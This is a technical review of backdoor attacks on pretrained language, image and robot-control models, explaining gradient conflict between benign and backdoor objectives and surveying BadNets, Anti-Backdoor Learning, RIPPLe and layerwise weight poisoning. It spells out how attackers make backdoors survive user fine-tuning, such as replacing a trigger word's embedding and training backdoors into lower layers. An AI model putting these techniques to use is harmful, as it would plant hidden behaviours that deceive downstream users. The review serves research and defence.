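# Why fine-tuning can fail to install a backdoor in a pretrained model: conflict between the benign and backdoor gradients

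## Backdoors, fine-tuning and opposed gradients

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model switch to behaviour an attacker chose when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves normally. The simplest way to install a backdoor is to add training examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's output. This works easily in many settings, but several papers on pretrained models report that it fails. They attribute the failure to conflicting gradients, meaning that the training steps that improve the ordinary task undo the steps that would teach the backdoor.

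### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most current language models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, a developer trains the model on a very large amount of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, the developer or a later user continues training the resulting weights (the numbers that determine what the model does) on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Kurita, Michel and Neubig point out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) that pretraining is too expensive for most practitioners, who download public weights and only do the fine-tuning themselves. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that pair an instruction with the response the model should give.

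Robot controllers are now made by the same process. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the black bowl" into robot movements. These models combine a vision encoder, a large language model and an action tokenizer, which represents movements as tokens, according to *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on them. OpenVLA, one of the first with public weights, divides robot actions into 256 bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

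Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A LoRA adapter is the cheaper alternative: the user freezes a pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. The layer then computes

Wx + γBAx

where x is the layer's input and γ a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 32, the user trains about 262,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. This matters for backdoors in two ways. An adapter has less room for a second behaviour than the full model has, and a gradient computed over the adapter's weights carries no information about the frozen ones.

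### The trigger and the measures of success

Ordinary poisoning can install a backdoor in a pretrained model, at least on a synthetic task and in models of a few hundred million parameters. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tunes language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. A fraction of the training examples open with a short fixed phrase, and in those the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the phrase makes the model agree with wrong suggestions on nearly every test prompt. Without the phrase, the model still answers about 88% of the questions correctly.

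The clean success rate is how often the model does its ordinary task when no trigger is present. Robot studies also need two measures for triggered inputs, which *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines. The untargeted success rate is how often the trigger makes the robot fail its instructed task in any way. The targeted success rate is how often the robot completes the specific task the attacker chose. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because many failures don't achieve the attacker's goal. On one group of simulated tasks, an earlier attack, GoBA, had an untargeted success rate of 94.2% and a targeted success rate of 35.6%. A model without a backdoor failed 5.8% of the same triggered episodes, so the untargeted rate also needs to be compared with a baseline.

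The last quantity is the poisoning rate, ρ, which is the fraction of training examples that carry both the trigger and the attacker's output.

### Two kinds of attacker

In data poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the training data, while someone else chooses the loss, the number of steps and which weights to train. In white-box fine-tuning, the attacker has the weights and runs the training before passing the model on. If the benign and backdoor gradients conflict, this attacker can train in stages, give the poisoned examples more weight or freeze part of the model. Opposed gradients therefore constrain data poisoning much more than white-box fine-tuning.

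The literature often doesn't distinguish data poisoning from weight editing. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) treats backdoors as a special type of data poisoning and lists attacks on the weights under that heading. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) instead counts fine-tuning on poisoned data as a method of editing weights. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) does distinguish them, contrasting conventional data poisoning with BadEdit, which changes the weights directly.

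In robotics, the disagreement is about one attack, BadVLA. *AttackVLA* classifies it as data poisoning, while Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, object that it often needs full control of the optimisation and is ineffective without it. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists an attacker's goals and capabilities separately. This separation is useful here because a data poisoner and a white-box attacker may share a goal but differ entirely in what they can do about a failed attempt.

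### Suppression, collapse and forgetting

"The backdoor failed" can also mean several things. In suppression, the model learns the ordinary task but not the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Huang and colleagues found that GoBA left a robot model called π0 with a clean success rate of 94.6% on one group of tasks, close to the 96.8% of an unpoisoned model, and a targeted success rate of 10.4%. Yet the same trigger made the robot fail its instructed task in 88.2% of episodes. The model had learned to react to the trigger, but not to perform the attacker's full sequence of movements. A low targeted success rate alone therefore does not show that the poisoned examples had no effect.

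In a collapse, the model fails at the ordinary task as well as the backdoor. Chen and colleagues report clean success rates between 4.5% and 17.5% for earlier attacks under data poisoning. They attribute the failures to benign gradients that overwhelm the backdoor's gradients. This explanation fits suppression, in which only the backdoor fails, better than it fits collapse, because a robot should still do its ordinary task when benign gradients dominate.

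Forgetting happens after a backdoor is installed and working, when further fine-tuning on clean data erases it, often only partially. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own backdoored model on clean data for 5,000 steps, targeted success fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. Clean success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so they suspect that part of the loss was a general decline in skill. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, describes experiments in which conventional fine-tuning was largely ineffective at removing backdoors.

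### Gradients and the angle between them

Training reduces a number called the loss. For ordinary examples, the loss is the benign objective, L_c, which is the average of −log P(correct output | input). It is small when the model gives the correct output a high probability. The backdoor objective, L_b, averages the same quantity over inputs that contain the trigger, with the attacker's output in place of the correct one.

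The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry for each trainable weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Write g_c for the gradient of the benign objective and g_b for that of the backdoor objective. The cosine between them is

cos(g_c, g_b) = g_c·g_b / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_b‖)

where g_c·g_b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. At a cosine of 1 the two gradients point the same way. At 0, a small step for one objective leaves the other where it was. Below 0, a small step that lowers one loss raises the other, and this is gradient conflict. Two directions drawn at random in a space of a million weights would almost always have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero, so a clearly negative value needs a reason.

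One reason the gradients conflict is that the inputs are similar. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, once in a plain prompt and once with Khilar's trigger phrase in front. A weight change that makes "Lima" more probable after the plain prompt will usually do the same after the triggered one, because nearly all of the text is identical. But the backdoor example trains the model to answer "Quito" to the triggered prompt. Chen and colleagues make the same argument for robots, whose two camera images may differ only in one added object. If this explanation is right, the conflict should weaken once the model represents the trigger distinctly enough to treat the two inputs differently.

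### One step of training on mixed data

When a share ρ of the examples carries the backdoor, training minimises the mixed loss

L = (1−ρ)L_c + ρL_b

With step size η, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η[(1−ρ)g_c + ρg_b]. For a small step, the change in any loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with the change in the weights. For the backdoor loss this gives

ΔL_b ≈ −η[(1−ρ) g_c·g_b + ρ‖g_b‖²]

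The term ρ‖g_b‖² is the progress due to the poisoned examples. It is always positive inside the bracket, so it always lowers the backdoor loss. The term (1−ρ) g_c·g_b is the side effect of the ordinary examples, and under gradient conflict it is negative. The backdoor loss falls only if the poisoned examples' own contribution is the larger of the two, which means

‖g_b‖ / ‖g_c‖ > −cos(g_c, g_b) × (1−ρ)/ρ

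Suppose the cosine between the two gradients is −0.4, about the value that Chen and colleagues measured in a robot model, and the backdoor gradient is three times as long as the benign one. If ‖g_c‖ is 1, the dot product is −1.2 and ‖g_b‖² is 9. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the bracket is 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 9 = 0.84, so the backdoor loss falls. At 5%, it is 0.95 × (−1.2) + 0.05 × 9 = −0.69, so the backdoor loss rises.

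The corresponding calculation for the benign loss gives ΔL_c ≈ −η[(1−ρ)‖g_c‖² + ρ g_c·g_b]. At a cosine of −0.4, the thresholds for the ratio ‖g_b‖/‖g_c‖ are these:

| Poisoning rate | Backdoor loss falls if the ratio is above | Benign loss falls if the ratio is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 10 |
| 5% | 7.6 | 47.5 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 247.5 |

Between the two thresholds, a step improves both objectives despite the conflict. Below the lower threshold, it improves only the ordinary task, which explains suppression. At a 1% poisoning rate, collapse would require either a backdoor gradient hundreds of times longer than the benign one or some other cause, such as unstable training.

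The poisoning rate also affects the lower threshold more than the angle does. Cutting the rate from 20% to 1% raises the threshold almost 25-fold, while changing the cosine from −0.4 to −0.8 would only double it. Even without conflict, a backdoor at a 1% rate improves by only ηρ‖g_b‖² per step, a hundredth of what the same step size would achieve on poisoned examples alone. A low poisoning rate is therefore enough to slow learning, and conflict can stop it entirely. An experiment that varies only the poisoning rate cannot separate these two effects.

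With ρ set to zero, the formula describes how a model forgets a backdoor during later fine-tuning. That fine-tuning contains no poisoned examples, so only the side effect, −η g_c·g_b, remains. Kurita and colleagues published this case in 2020. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses the opposite case, in which the two gradients point the same way and fine-tuning that improves performance on the ordinary task also keeps the backdoor loss from rising.

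The formula holds only for small steps of plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, so the model no longer moves exactly along the gradient, and the cosine of the raw gradients becomes a less accurate guide.

### Delay and lasting failure

The formula describes a single step, but the gradients change during training. As the model learns the ordinary task, g_c shrinks towards zero and so does the harmful term, while ρ‖g_b‖² remains. A ratio of 39.6 that looks like a serious obstacle at the start of a run may therefore matter little near the end, when the benign gradient has almost vanished. If some set of weights satisfies both objectives, the conflict may only delay the backdoor.

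Research on class imbalance, where some classes have far fewer training examples than others, shows this kind of delay. It does not concern backdoors, but the algebra is the same. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) derive the condition 1 + C·cos α > 0 for a class's loss to fall. Here α is the angle between the two classes' gradients, and C is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of this class's gradient. When the lengths include each class's share of the data, this is the inequality above. In an experiment with 60 common examples for every rare one, accuracy rose to 100% on the common class and dropped to zero on the rare class within the first pass through the data. The model began to learn the rare class only after the common class's gradient had become small, and this delay grew with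 the imbalance. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) also reports that rare-class accuracy falls to 0% early and later recovers, though a few datasets show little effect. It connects these exceptions to the view that imbalance does little harm when the classes are well separated.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, measured the delay in training steps. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. The network told the common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare by step 150, and distinguished the two rare digits only at step 183. When the rare digits had more weight in the loss, the network learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without the extra weight reaches the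 same end state if the model has enough capacity. The comparison with backdoors is imperfect because a rare digit looks different from a common one, while a triggered input is almost a copy of a clean one, which should make the backdoor harder to separate.

The poisoning rate governs how fast a backdoor is learned, but a permanent failure needs another explanation. One candidate is limited capacity. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies two-way classification and assumes that the learner finds a classifier with the fewest possible training errors, which removes the question of speed. It defines memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a class of models can assign arbitrary labels without changing its answers on ordinary data. A successful attack exists if and only if this number is at least one for the sets that the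 available triggers can produce. In this theory, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the complexity of the model class and the error that the attacker will tolerate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can be vanishingly small.

The model must also be able to detect the trigger. One of Manoj and Blum's theorems covers triggers that don't change the features used by ordinary data but do change at least one feature that is zero in ordinary data. If a frozen vision encoder instead gives the same features for an image with and without the trigger, the rest of the model receives the same input with two different required outputs, and no setting of its weights can satisfy both. If the poisoned images are otherwise a fair sample of the clean ones, the model minimizes the usual loss by giving the attacker's output a probability equal to the poisoning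 rate. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this suppresses the backdoor, and longer training will not change that.

Training settles at a permanent compromise when (1−ρ)g_c + ρg_b = 0, where g_c and g_b are the benign and backdoor gradients and ρ is the poisoning rate. If neither gradient is zero there, they point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and at a 1% poisoning rate the backdoor gradient is 99 times as long as the benign one. A steady cosine of −0.4 therefore doesn't prove deadlock, although noise from small training batches makes the measurement less precise in practice.

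The remaining cause is that the run is too short. If Zhao and Thrampoulidis had stopped at step 100, their network would have looked incapable of separating rare digits from common ones, but it could do so 50 steps later. Fine-tuning runs are often short, and in data poisoning the victim decides when to stop, so a backdoor that would have appeared later counts as a failure. The direct check is to train for longer at the same poisoning rate, which can install a delayed backdoor but not one that the model lacks the capacity or features to represent.

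## Backdoors learned easily in training from scratch (2017–2021)

In early experiments, image classifiers trained from scratch on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned images learned the backdoor reliably, and usually before they had mastered their ordinary task. These results gave little reason to expect that a model would learn a backdoor late, or never learn it. Any explanation of the later failures in pretrained models must also explain why these attacks succeeded with the same kind of mixed loss.

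### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network and checks only its accuracy on ordinary images. The company is malicious and can change anything about the training, but it mainly uses simple poisoning. It adds copies of some training images, with the trigger inserted and the labels changed, and trains on the enlarged set.

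Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small bright pattern, in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. They ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for each pairing of a true digit with a wrong one. The network failed to output the attacker's chosen digit on at most 0.09% of triggered test images, and its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger turned each digit into the next one up, so the network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. Its error on triggered images was 0.56%, about the same as an unpoisoned network's 0.50% on ordinary digits. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

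Training did not always converge at first, so in some runs Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size. Only a white-box attacker, who controls training, can make these changes, so a few of these attacks might have failed with data poisoning alone.

The second test used a detector of US traffic signs. When a stop sign carried a sticker-like trigger, the poisoned networks classified it as a speed-limit sign in 90% to 94% of cases. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of the unpoisoned network's 90.0%. In another version, the attacker wanted any wrong answer, and the poisoned network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the unpoisoned network.

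Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor survives when a user adapts the network to a new task. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting networks had these accuracies:

| Starting point | Ordinary Swedish signs | Triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
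| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger response amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the unpoisoned network's by 2.5, so the backdoor survived in a weakened form. The abstract of *BadNets* gives an average drop of 25%, which matches only the network in which the attacker strengthened the trigger-sensitive neurons by hand. The test was also easy for the backdoor, because the user's training didn't change the layers that detect the trigger. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of backdoor attacks, suggests that the retrained layers matter so little because a backdoor moves triggered inputs towards the target class in feature space, and the layers on top are usually simple enough to pass that shift on.

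### The network learns the poisoned examples first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tracked when a network learns a backdoor by recording the loss on clean and poisoned examples separately throughout training. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean examples was still falling steadily.

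This is the reverse of the class-imbalance experiments, in which the network learned the rare class last. It also means that the network could learn the backdoor before the benign gradient shrank. Li and colleagues attribute the speed to the backdoor task being easier, since a clean dataset always contains hard images, whereas the trigger always indicates the target class. They add that networks learn stronger attacks faster, but their results support this only loosely, since two of the three slower attacks still reached targeted success rates above 99%.

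Low poisoning rates made the loss fall more slowly but seldom prevented the backdoor. At 0.5%, or 250 images, four of six attacks still had targeted success rates near 100%. At 1%, the weak attacks were the two "clean-label" ones, with success rates of 62% and 54%. A clean-label attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and doesn't change their labels. The ordinary content of these images already predicts the label, so the network probably learns to rely less on the trigger.

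Li and colleagues turned the gap between the curves into a defence for someone who must train on data of unknown quality. It works in two stages:

1. Early in training, whenever the loss on an example drops below a fixed threshold, the procedure reverses the gradient for that example and pushes the loss back up. Clean examples hover around the threshold. Poisoned examples fall too fast for the correction to hold them, so they end up with the lowest losses, and the defender sets aside the lowest 1% of the data.
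2. Later, the procedure trains normally on the rest of the data but raises the loss on the isolated examples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

Against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the examples the defender isolated by sorting on loss alone were poisoned, compared with 100% when the defender also used the threshold. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the full defence cut the average targeted success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% and left the clean success rate about the same. It failed against some attacks when 70% of the data was poisoned.

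In the second stage, the network still trains on most of the poisoned images, which reinforces the backdoor, yet unlearning a tenth of them is enough to remove it. This suggests that the gradients from the poisoned images all push the network towards one shared rule, since the result would be hard to explain if the network had memorised each image separately.

### Why the trigger is so easy to learn

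In a linear model, each example changes a weight in proportion to the input value at that position. *AEVA* (2021), a paper on detecting backdoors, uses such a model and notes that the trigger is identical in every poisoned example. The changes to the trigger's weights therefore add up. With 100 poisoned examples and equal errors, the weight on a trigger pixel of value 1 changes by a total of 100 units. For an ordinary pixel that is +1 or −1 at random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 10 units.

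Clean examples may also leave the trigger's weights alone. Take a model with the score ux + vz, where x is +1 or −1 and stands for the content of the image, and z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. In clean examples the correct label is the sign of x. In poisoned examples x is −1, z is 1 and the label is positive. If both weights start at zero and the loss is the standard one for two classes, the gradients are

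g_c = (−½, 0) and g_b = (½, −½)

The clean and backdoor gradients have a cosine of −0.71, a severe conflict. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the first step of training raises the backdoor loss. But the second entry of g_c is zero, so clean examples never push v down, while every poisoned example pushes it up. Eventually v exceeds u and the trigger works. With a more prominent trigger (z = 3), the cosine is −0.32 and the backdoor loss falls from the first step. A backdoor can therefore be easy to learn even when the cosine over all the weights is negative, provided that some weights respond to the trigger and are not used on clean data.

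Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. If the inputs have d dimensions but ordinary data occupy only s of them, the memorization capacity is at least d − s, and a capacity of k lets an attacker install k different triggers at once. If d is large enough compared with s, a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. The clean gradient of a linear model is a weighted sum of the clean inputs, so it has no component in the unused dimensions, just as g_c has a zero in the example above.

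The theory also includes cases where the attack fails. If the data fill a solid convex region, a linear classifier through the origin has no spare capacity and no backdoor exists. Even with spare dimensions, if the trigger moves inputs only a short distance, a limit on weight size can prevent the learner from fitting both clean and poisoned examples with the required margin. By contrast, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) constructs attacks in which a single poisoned example, if strong enough, installs a backdoor with limited effect on the ordinary task.

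Not every successful attack pairs a fixed pattern with a fixed output. In the digit test where each triggered digit became the next one up, the output depended on both the trigger and the original digit, and the network still learned the rule. Researchers also disagree about what the network learns internally. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) summarises the common view that the trigger acts as a shortcut, making the features of poisoned inputs cluster apart from those of clean inputs. It cites two attacks by Qi and colleagues as counterexamples to that separation.

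### Measured angles between the two tasks

The linear example predicts a conflict that real networks need not have. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measured the angle directly in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They fed it a batch of clean examples and a batch of poisoned ones, averaged the gradient over each batch and computed the angle between the two averages. Four of their attacks show the range, with the cosines worked out from the published angles:

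| Attack and type of trigger | Angle after 10 epochs (cosine) | Targeted success after 10 epochs | Angle after 100 epochs (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 72° (0.30) | 100% | 79° (0.19) |
| Blend, a pattern mixed into the image | 61° (0.49) | 100% | 73° (0.30) |
| WaNet, a slight warping | 62° (0.46) | 95% | 65° (0.42) |
| Composite, a combination of ordinary features | 40° (0.77) | 93% | 43° (0.73) |

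Zhang and colleagues follow earlier work in counting gradients about 70° apart as orthogonal. Every angle in their comparison of attacks is below 90°, so every cosine is positive and none of the gradients conflict. Their term "low orthogonality" means that the gradients are more aligned, as with the composite trigger, not opposed. When they restricted a backdoor to images of one class, the network had to use ordinary features as well as the trigger, and the angle fell to about 50°.

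If the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, they conflict little, and the poisoning rate should matter less. This fits the experiments, where a patch trigger had a targeted success rate of 100% at poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, and the angle between the gradients stayed between 78° and 80°.

Orthogonality should also protect an installed backdoor. If clean training moves the weights at right angles to the gradient of the model's output on a triggered input, that output stays nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by training a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. The targeted success rate was 100% after each stage.

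Their second property, linearity, is the degree to which the neurons most active on poisoned inputs respond linearly to small disturbances. It was 0.99 out of 1 for BadNets and about 0.7 for the composite attack. Both properties help predict which defences will work, and some later defences use differences between the gradients.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the first measurement came after 10 epochs, when the targeted success rate was already at least 93% for every attack. The evidence therefore cannot rule out a gradient conflict during the first few epochs, when the network was learning the backdoor.

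### What changes in a pretrained model

Fine-tuning can install a backdoor in a pretrained network even when some layers are frozen. Li and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only its last block on data that was about 9% poisoned. The targeted success rate was 100%. However, the network was a classifier with one label per image, and the trigger was an easily visible patch.

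A network trained from scratch can learn the trigger before it has learned to recognise objects. A pretrained model already has strong features for ordinary content, so the trigger loses much of that advantage. Because triggered inputs resemble clean ones, the pretrained model then tends to give the ordinary answer.

Training from scratch can present poisoned examples to a network far more often than fine-tuning does. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a network trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 images processes 500 poisoned images 100 times each, for a total of 50,000 presentations. Fine-tuning for three epochs on 5,000 examples at the same rate gives 150.

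Freezing a vision encoder matters most when its existing features respond weakly to the trigger. The digit networks in *BadNets* learned first-layer filters specifically to detect the trigger, but a frozen encoder cannot learn new filters.

Language and robot models also have more structured outputs than classifiers. To hijack a classifier, the trigger only has to raise the score of one label. A language model has to produce a sequence of words, and a robot model has to produce a sequence of movements that suits the positions of nearby objects. The movement that the trigger should cause therefore varies from scene to scene, so the poisoned examples no longer all push the weights towards one constant output. This makes BadNets-style poisoning much harder in the later robot studies that use it as a baseline than it was in the original attack.

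## Backdoored weights that a user fine-tunes again (2020–2026)

Kurita and colleagues first worked out the idea that the benign and backdoor gradients can oppose each other, but they were studying a different problem from failed poisoning. In their setting, an attacker publishes pretrained weights that already contain a working backdoor, and a user then fine-tunes them on clean data, outside the attacker's control. Their evidence therefore concerns how a model forgets a backdoor. A backdoor that disappears during clean fine-tuning might still be easy to install by training on a mix of clean and poisoned data.

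### The effect of one clean step

The attacker wants weights θ that give a low backdoor loss after the user has fine-tuned them, so the quantity to minimise is L_b(FT(θ)), where FT is the user's whole fine-tuning run. Minimising it exactly would require repeating that run for every candidate θ. A simpler method is to ignore the user's fine-tuning and train on triggered examples until the backdoor works. Kurita and colleagues warn that this poisoned training can damage performance on the ordinary task, and that the user's fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. They attribute both problems to gradients that point in opposing directions.

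Their argument is the mixed-training formula at a poisoning rate of zero. With step size η, benign gradient g_c and backdoor gradient g_b, the user's first step changes the backdoor loss by

L_b(θ − ηg_c) − L_b(θ) ≈ −η g_b·g_c

If the inner product g_b·g_c is −1.2 and the step size is 0.01, the user's step raises the backdoor loss by about 0.012.

### The RIPPLe penalty

Kurita and colleagues turn this into a training method called RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning). The attacker minimises

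L_b(θ) + λ max(0, −g_b·g_c)

The first term trains the backdoor. In the second, the minus sign turns a negative inner product into a positive penalty, so an inner product of −1.2 adds 1.2λ to the loss. The maximum with zero removes the penalty once the gradients stop conflicting, so aligning them further does not reduce this term. The coefficient λ weights the penalty relative to the first term. The penalty only discourages conflict, unlike gradient projection, which later methods use to remove the conflicting part of a step.

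The penalty depends on the inner product rather than the cosine, so training can reduce it by shrinking a gradient as well as by changing the angle between the gradients. Once the model fits the triggered examples almost perfectly, g_b is close to zero, so the penalty is small whatever the angle.

The attacker needs data like the user's to compute g_c. Kurita and colleagues tried both the user's dataset and a public dataset for a similar task.

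### Results on three tasks

The experiments used BERT, a language model that the user fine-tunes to classify text. The attacker wanted the trigger to make the model classify negative reviews as positive, toxic comments as harmless, and spam as legitimate. The table shows targeted success after the user's fine-tuning. The last column shows the results when the attacker also changes the trigger word's embedding, which the next part explains.

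| Task and the attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with a new embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, user's dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment, IMDb reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Toxicity, user's dataset | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Toxicity, Twitter posts | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Spam, user's dataset | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
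| Spam, Lingspam messages | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

In the sentiment task, plain poisoning usually survived fine-tuning. It also reached 100% targeted success when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews, so the penalty raised that rate in only one of the four settings. There the gain was large, and accuracy on ordinary reviews also rose, from 83.1% to 92.7%. On toxicity, where plain poisoning with other data left room for improvement, the penalty added six to eight points.

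On spam detection, plain poisoning appeared to succeed, but the model's score on ordinary mail (macro F1, an average over the two classes) fell from 99.0 to 41.0. A model that accepted nearly every message as legitimate, with or without the trigger, would produce figures like these. With the penalty, the ordinary score recovered to 98.8 and targeted success fell to 0.4%, the same as for an unpoisoned model. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such strong ordinary signals that a trigger can hardly outweigh them. Because the 0.4% was measured after fine-tuning, it doesn't show whether the user's training erased the backdoor or the penalty stopped it from forming.

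### Replacing the trigger's embedding

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If the trigger is a rare word that never occurs in the user's data, clean fine-tuning produces almost no gradient on that word's vector and leaves it nearly unchanged. Kurita and colleagues exploit this by replacing the vector, before RIPPLe training, with an average of the vectors of words that already indicate the attacker's target class, such as "great" for positive sentiment. Clean fine-tuning still changes the rest of the network, but the trigger starts with a meaning that training on the ordinary task tends to preserve.

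The contribution of each part becomes clearer under harsher fine-tuning, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and smaller batches. These are the targeted success rates for sentiment:

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | New embedding only, then plain poisoning | New embedding, then RIPPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's dataset | 39.5% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 10.3% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 52.8% |
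| Yelp | 25.5% | 14.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

Averaged over the four rows, the penalty alone raises success by about four points over plain poisoning, and the new embedding alone raises it by 21. With the embedding unchanged, the penalty lowers success for Yelp and Amazon. With the new embedding, the penalty raises success in three of the four cases. Kurita and colleagues describe the two parts as complementary, which fits most of the table. But the new embedding, which clean training barely changes, gives the larger and steadier gain.

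Replacing the embedding without any poisoned training gave success rates of 30% to 39%, compared with 6.3% for an unpoisoned model. Some of the effect therefore comes from the trigger acting like a strongly positive word.

### Why a penalty at the starting weights weakens

RIPPLe controls the inner product at the weights that the attacker publishes, and the user then takes many steps away from them. Suppose, to keep the algebra simple, that the benign gradient stays constant. After a number of steps whose sizes add up to s, the backdoor loss is approximately

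L_b(θ) − s g_b·g_c + ½s²κ

where κ is the curvature of the backdoor loss along the benign gradient. Near a minimum of the backdoor loss, where a successful attacker leaves the weights, κ is positive or zero. The first-order term grows in proportion to s and the curvature term in proportion to s². With a favourable inner product of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the backdoor loss falls until s reaches 0.1, returns to its starting value at 0.2 and rises from there.

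At an exact minimum of the backdoor loss, g_b and the inner product are both zero. The penalty then adds nothing to the training loss, but clean training can still damage the backdoor through curvature alone.

In practice the benign gradient shrinks and changes direction during the run, so the formula explains why protection fades but can't predict when. The experimental results match it only in part. Raising the learning rate 2.5-fold cut the success rate of RIPPLe with the new embedding from 100% to 65.0%. Cutting the batch size to a quarter, which quadruples the number of steps for the same number of passes through the data, left the success rate at 99.7%. The size of each step evidently mattered more than the number of steps. Kurita and colleagues also tried the harsher settings in the attacker's own training and saw no improvement, so a mismatch between the two stages is unlikely to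 be the sole cause.

### Training the backdoor into lower layers

Another way to slow forgetting is to put the backdoor in weights that the user's training hardly changes. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) starts from earlier findings that fine-tuning mainly changes a network's upper layers, while the lower ones hold more general features. Plain poisoning computes its loss from the top layer's output, so most of the backdoor ends up in the layers that the user's training changes most.

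Their method attaches the same classifier to the output of every layer and adds up the benign and backdoor losses over all of them. The lowest layers must therefore separate triggered text from clean text without relying on the layers above. The method doesn't use gradient angles, but the inner product g_b·g_c may explain why it works. It is a sum over all the weights, so layers where the benign gradient is small contribute little to it, however badly the two gradients are aligned there.

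The sentiment tests used a learning rate five times the standard one in Kurita and colleagues' experiments. Targeted success after fine-tuning was as follows:

| User's data | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, short film reviews | SST-2 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDb, long film reviews | IMDb | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
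| IMDb | SST-2 | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |

An unpoisoned model put about 9% of the triggered reviews in the attacker's class, so the backdoor from plain poisoning had almost disappeared. The layerwise backdoor remained in weakened form, but it reduced clean accuracy on SST-2 to 89.5%, compared with 91.0% for RIPPLe and 92.5% for an unpoisoned model.

Review length, as well as forgetting, contributes to the low figure in the last row. IMDb reviews average about 230 words, and a single trigger has little weight in a text that long. When the test reviews contained ten triggers, the layerwise method's success rate rose from 15.0% to 55.7%. On one spam dataset, the layerwise method reached 48.4%, compared with 20.4% for RIPPLe, but all three methods stayed below 3% when the attacker had trained on different mail.

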